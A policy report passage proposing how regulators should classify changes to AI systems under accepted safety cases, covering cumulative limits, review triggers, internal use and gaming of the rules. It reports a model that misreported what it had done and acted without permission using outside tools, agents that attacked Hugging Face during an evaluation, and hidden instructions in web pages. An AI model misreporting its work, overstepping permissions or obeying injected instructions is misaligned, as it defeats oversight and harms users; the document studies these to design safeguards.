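Before making any change, the developer answers eight questions in writing. "Don't know" counts as "yes".

| Question | Adapted from |
|---|---|
| Could the change make a claim in the accepted case false, or leave it without valid evidence? | HSE's test of material change |
| Does it remove, weaken or replace a control on the critical list? | Australia's 2025 trigger |
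| Could it increase a dangerous ability, given the strongest scaffold and budget an attacker could use? | The American nuclear criteria on likelihood and consequences |
| Could it cause harm in a way the case does not cover? | The American criteria on new accidents and malfunctions |
| Does it change the tests behind the case, or how the developer scores them? | The American criterion on methods of evaluation |
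| Does it take the total change since acceptance past a cumulative limit? | Australia's rule on series of modifications |
| Does it bring in new users, uses or tools, including inside the company? | METR's list of points at which to test |
| Could serious harm follow if the change were wrong and nothing else limited the damage? | ONR's "unmitigated consequence" |

A "yes" to the last question also means that someone outside the team that made the change must answer the first six again, using test results instead of the design. San Onofre's engineers compared the old generators with how they believed the new ones would work, and a developer could make the same mistake with a checkpoint. Anyone who answers "no" based on a test must state how large a deterioration the test could have missed.

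The answers put the change in one of four classes:

| Class | When it applies | What the developer does | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | All eight answers are "no" | Records the change and the reasons | At once |
| Notify | "Yes" only to one or both of the last two questions | Sends the regulator the answers and evidence | After two working days, unless the regulator reclassifies it |
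| Planned | "Yes" to any of the first five questions, but an authorised plan describes the change and it passes every test in the plan | Sends the regulator the results on the day of release | At once |
| Accept before use | "Yes" to any of the first five questions and no plan covers the change, or the total change passes a cumulative limit | Resubmits the safety case | When the regulator accepts it, with a target of 30 days |

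The planned class follows the FDA's change control plans. *Silent Updates* proposes a simpler scheme with three triggers. A shift in dangerous abilities or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would go into a disclosure log. The scheme does not need a regulator's acceptance, so it would be easier to adopt, but it could not stop a release.

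The EU's rule for high-risk systems has fewer classes of change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification legally creates a new system, which needs a new assessment. Because so much depends on whether a modification counts as substantial, a provider has a strong motive to find that it does not. The intermediate classes reduce the burden on a provider that honestly reports a significant change.

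### Six changes classified

| Change | Deciding fact | Class |
|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | Evidence about the old model's outputs does not carry over | Accept before use |
| Reinforcement learning checkpoint | Both ability and conduct may have changed | Planned if it passes every test, otherwise accept before use |
| Narrow customer fine-tune | The developer still holds the weights and runs the filter | Planned, with automatic tests |
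| Browser and memory tools | Text reaches the model by a route the filter does not read | Accept before use |
| Loosened misuse classifier | A listed control gets weaker | Accept before use |
| Compressed copy of the weights | The weights differ slightly, and each attempt costs less | Planned if it passes every test, otherwise accept before use |

The reinforcement learning checkpoint is harder to classify than a new pretrained model because it may look like a small step from an accepted one. GPT-6.1 Astra shows the risk. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testing only for dangerous abilities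 could have let the model through, so the plan must also set limits on behaviour.

The test also needs enough runs. If a checkpoint fails the attack tasks in all 40 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 2%, the developer would need about 150 failures in a row.

Suppose a customer, such as a hospital, fine-tunes the chatbot on its own notes through the developer's online service. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tune that cut a model's rate of recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The chatbot's safety case is about cyberattacks, so its tests would miss a change like this. A plan for customer fine-tunes can protect only the claims in the safety case, so the hospital itself would have to check the medical advice. A developer with thousands of such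 customers would need to run the plan's tests automatically and refuse to serve any fine-tune that failed.

Once the model has a browser, it is still true that every user request passes through the filter, but that is no longer enough protection. The model now reads web pages too, and an attacker can hide instructions in one. The attack tasks also need repeating, because the model had no browser when it failed them.

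A developer may loosen the classifier because customers complain that it blocks harmless requests. If the share of harmful requests it blocks falls from 99% to 98%, the expected number of harmful answers rises from five a month to ten. An authorised plan could allow a new threshold that reduced false alarms while still blocking 99% of harmful requests, but this change would not qualify.

Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. Engineers may regard the result as the same model, which is the "like for like" mistake again. Customers may not know about the change, since only one of the seven hosting companies in *Silent Updates* disclosed the precision at which it ran its models. The hash would reveal it, and the developer would then have to repeat the refusal and attack tests. Compression can also help attackers, because if the compressed model costs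 a quarter as much to run, they can make four attempts for the price of one. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is nearly 8%.

None of these six changes belongs in the two lightest classes, but many everyday changes would. Correcting a spelling mistake on the login page would go in the log. Selling the chatbot in another country would need only a notification if the accepted case already assumed any member of the public might use it.

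### A limit on cumulative change

Suppose 15 successive changes each raise the filter's miss rate by 5% of its current value:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

The miss rate roughly doubles, from 1% to about 2.08%. (If each change added 5% of the original rate, the total increase would be 75%.) Comparing each version with the one before would almost never reveal this doubling. The developer would have to test each version on about 640,000 harmful requests to detect a rise from 1% to 1.05% with 80% power, but on only about 2,000 to detect the full rise to 2.08%. The cumulative rule should therefore compare every version with the accepted baseline.

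If the limit were 25% above the baseline, the fifth of these changes would require acceptance. Detecting a 25% rise takes about 28,000 requests per version, which is feasible for an automatic filter test but not for simulated network attacks. For measures that are difficult to test, counting changes is more practical. For instance, the developer could be required to repeat all the tests in the safety case after ten planned changes.

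The limit also has to cover combinations of measures. Suppose the number of harmful requests, the share that the filter misses and the share of missed requests that the model answers each rise by 20%. No single increase reaches 25%, but together they raise the expected number of harmful answers by 73%, from five a month to between eight and nine.

### Calendar time or capability growth as the clock

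A calendar date is easy to check, but models can improve by different amounts in the same interval. Between six-monthly reviews, their abilities would grow 2.8-fold if they doubled every four months, but only 1.4-fold if they doubled every year. Progress elsewhere matters even for a chatbot that has not changed, since newer models may be better at finding requests that get past its filter.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested using capability as the trigger, so that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models. They favoured setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A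 model that typically gave the correct next token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of eight, and a better model would score lower.

Perplexity alone is a poor basis for timing reviews. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also would not change if a model were given a new browser or scaffold.

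Under the illustrative rule, the developer reviews the whole safety case every six months, on dates set when the case is first accepted, and earlier if its best model passes a threshold on tests of dangerous abilities. A faulty capability measure could therefore bring a review forward but not delay one past its scheduled date.

Exceptions to the calendar date need careful wording. OpenAI's framework lets the company skip a six-monthly update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The EU Code also mentions the model's tendencies and means of acting, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. A model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable would therefore seem to qualify for the exception, although OpenAI's separate trigger for a materially undermined justification might still apply.

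### New findings and incidents

The rule would also require a review after an incident or an important new finding, with triggers close to those in the EU Code. The drafter still has to decide what happens to the chatbot during the review.

OpenAI's recent practice suggests possible triggers for review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees with limited access to a long-running model saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it then extended its monitoring rule to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

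Under the illustrative rule, the developer would have 24 hours to try to reproduce a credible finding. If it confirmed the fault or could not rule it out, it would have to stop the affected use or show the regulator that the remaining controls were sufficient. It would then have 14 days to finish the review. If the developer had no time to reproduce the finding, anyone could shut down a competitor's product by publishing a fake exploit, but a much longer period would leave the public exposed to a real one.

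### Who classifies a change

As at nuclear plants, the regulator would have too many changes to classify each one in advance, and there are too few outside evaluators to do it instead, so the practical choice is to let the developer classify most of them. But the developer profits when a change goes into a lower class, so the law would classify a few. A new pretrained model, the loss of a listed control and the first release of a model's weights would always need acceptance. Evaluators would sample the rest, including changes the developer had only logged, and the regulator could reclassify any of them. An unreasonable classification would be an offence even if no harm followed.

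Developers may not resist all of this. Dario Amodei has called for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

### Whether internal use counts

Some of the most serious risks arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, and no customer was using them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. By November 2026, a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to employee use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

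The main objection to rules on internal use is that they can delay safety work. When OpenAI tightened security for Astra, it had to leave a significant number of training and evaluation workloads paused and move safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Testing a model is also internal use, so a developer that needed acceptance before any use could not gather the evidence to get it.

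The rule should therefore depend on what the model can access and do. A developer could test a model in a sealed environment after logging it, but would notify the regulator before employees used it for ordinary work. The most capable models would need the regulator's acceptance before employees used them this way. METR's template offers a possible threshold, which covers models that succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or that more than double researchers' speed. The template requires a governance board and an outside organisation to approve a safety case for internal use of such a model.

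### Third-party fine-tunes and open weights

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with modifiers, the companies that modify other developers' models. Regulators can impose duties on modifiers, make the original developer limit what modifiers can do, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. Modifiers are numerous, and many know too little about the underlying model to assess the risk. The original developer has more resources but cannot predict every modification, and it may become too restrictive if it has to answer for all of them. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and they would add duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

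This division works well if the duty falls on whoever has control. When a customer fine-tunes the chatbot on the developer's servers, the developer should remain the duty holder, because it can test the result and refuse to run it. When another company builds a scaffold around the chatbot, the original developer may never see it, so that company should become the duty holder for the combined system if the scaffold could give the system a dangerous ability beyond the accepted limits.

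A compute threshold would not identify such companies, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises doubts about whether compute captures the differences that matter. But a test based on effects is harder for a small company to apply. The original developer could help by offering its attack tasks as an online service that returns only a score.

A regulator that withdraws its acceptance cannot retrieve weights that a developer has already published. It would therefore have to decide once, before release, on the assumption that someone will remove every safeguard and fine-tune the model for attacks. The safety case could rely only on what the model would be unable to do even after those changes. METR's template rules out open release for a model that could significantly help non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. Supporters of open models can fairly object that this denies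 researchers and small companies a useful model because of what a few people might do with it. The objection is strongest when equally capable weights are already public, so the safety case should be allowed to take that into account.

After release, the developer would still have to watch for new findings and warn the regulator and users.

### Urgent safety fixes

If a developer had to wait 30 days to repair a filter, attackers could exploit the fault in the meantime. But if any change called a safety fix could skip the wait, developers would have an incentive to overuse the label, and hurried changes can cause new harm.

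A narrower exemption would cover changes that only restrict the system. The developer could immediately block more requests, remove a tool, suspend users or return to an earlier accepted version. It would notify the regulator within 24 hours and submit the revised case within 14 days. If it missed the 14-day deadline, it would have to suspend the affected service rather than undo the change, because undoing it would restore the fault.

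Retraining would not qualify, even if it was meant to make the model refuse more, because it could change other behaviour too. The developer would have to restrict the service while it tested the retrained model. A new filter also needs a quick check, because if it crashes, the server could send requests straight to the model, bypassing the old filter as well.

### How a developer could game the rules

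The simplest way to avoid resubmission is to split a large change into small ones. The cumulative limit makes this less useful, and several changes that each fall just short of a limit would be a warning sign of splitting.

When the regulator accepts a change, it should reset the baseline only for the measures it re-examined. Otherwise, a developer could erase accumulated changes in one measure by submitting an unrelated change. Suppose the filter's miss rate has risen by 24%, just below the limit, and the developer submits a change to the browser. If acceptance reset every baseline, the 24% would no longer count toward the limit, even though the regulator had examined only the browser.

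Developers can also hide changes by reusing a model's name. *Silent Updates* traced ten releases of one DeepSeek model under the same name over 19 months. DeepSeek published those updates in its release notes, but a user who saw only the name would not have known about them. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a service for programmers disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. Publishing a hash of the model's weights would help, but a developer could publish a false one, so an evaluator inside the company would have to check it against the weights on the servers.

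*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company could also adapt a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The eight screening questions make this tactic difficult because they concern a change's effects on the safety case, not the method used.

A developer that knows the tests can game them in a subtler way, by improving its scores without reducing the risk. Evaluators can rotate the tests and keep some secret, although *Silent Updates* warns that this will not eliminate the problem. Outsiders may also hesitate to run their own tests, because six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or competing uses. The paper recommends legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

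A developer could also repeat a test until the model passed and report only the last result. To prevent this, the rules could require the developer to record every run in storage that nobody can edit. OpenAI has recommended write-once storage for records of its agents' activity, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

The rules could discourage safety improvements even if nobody tried to cheat. Replacing a filter with a better one means answering "yes" to the question about controls, so a busy team might keep the old one. A developer might also avoid looking for faults, since each finding would trigger a 24-hour deadline. An authorised plan for better filters would reduce the first problem, and lighter penalties for self-reported faults would reduce the second.

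The regulator can check the records for both effects. It should be concerned if the model has changed ten times since anyone updated the filter, if known faults stay open for longer each year, or if outsiders find most of the serious faults.
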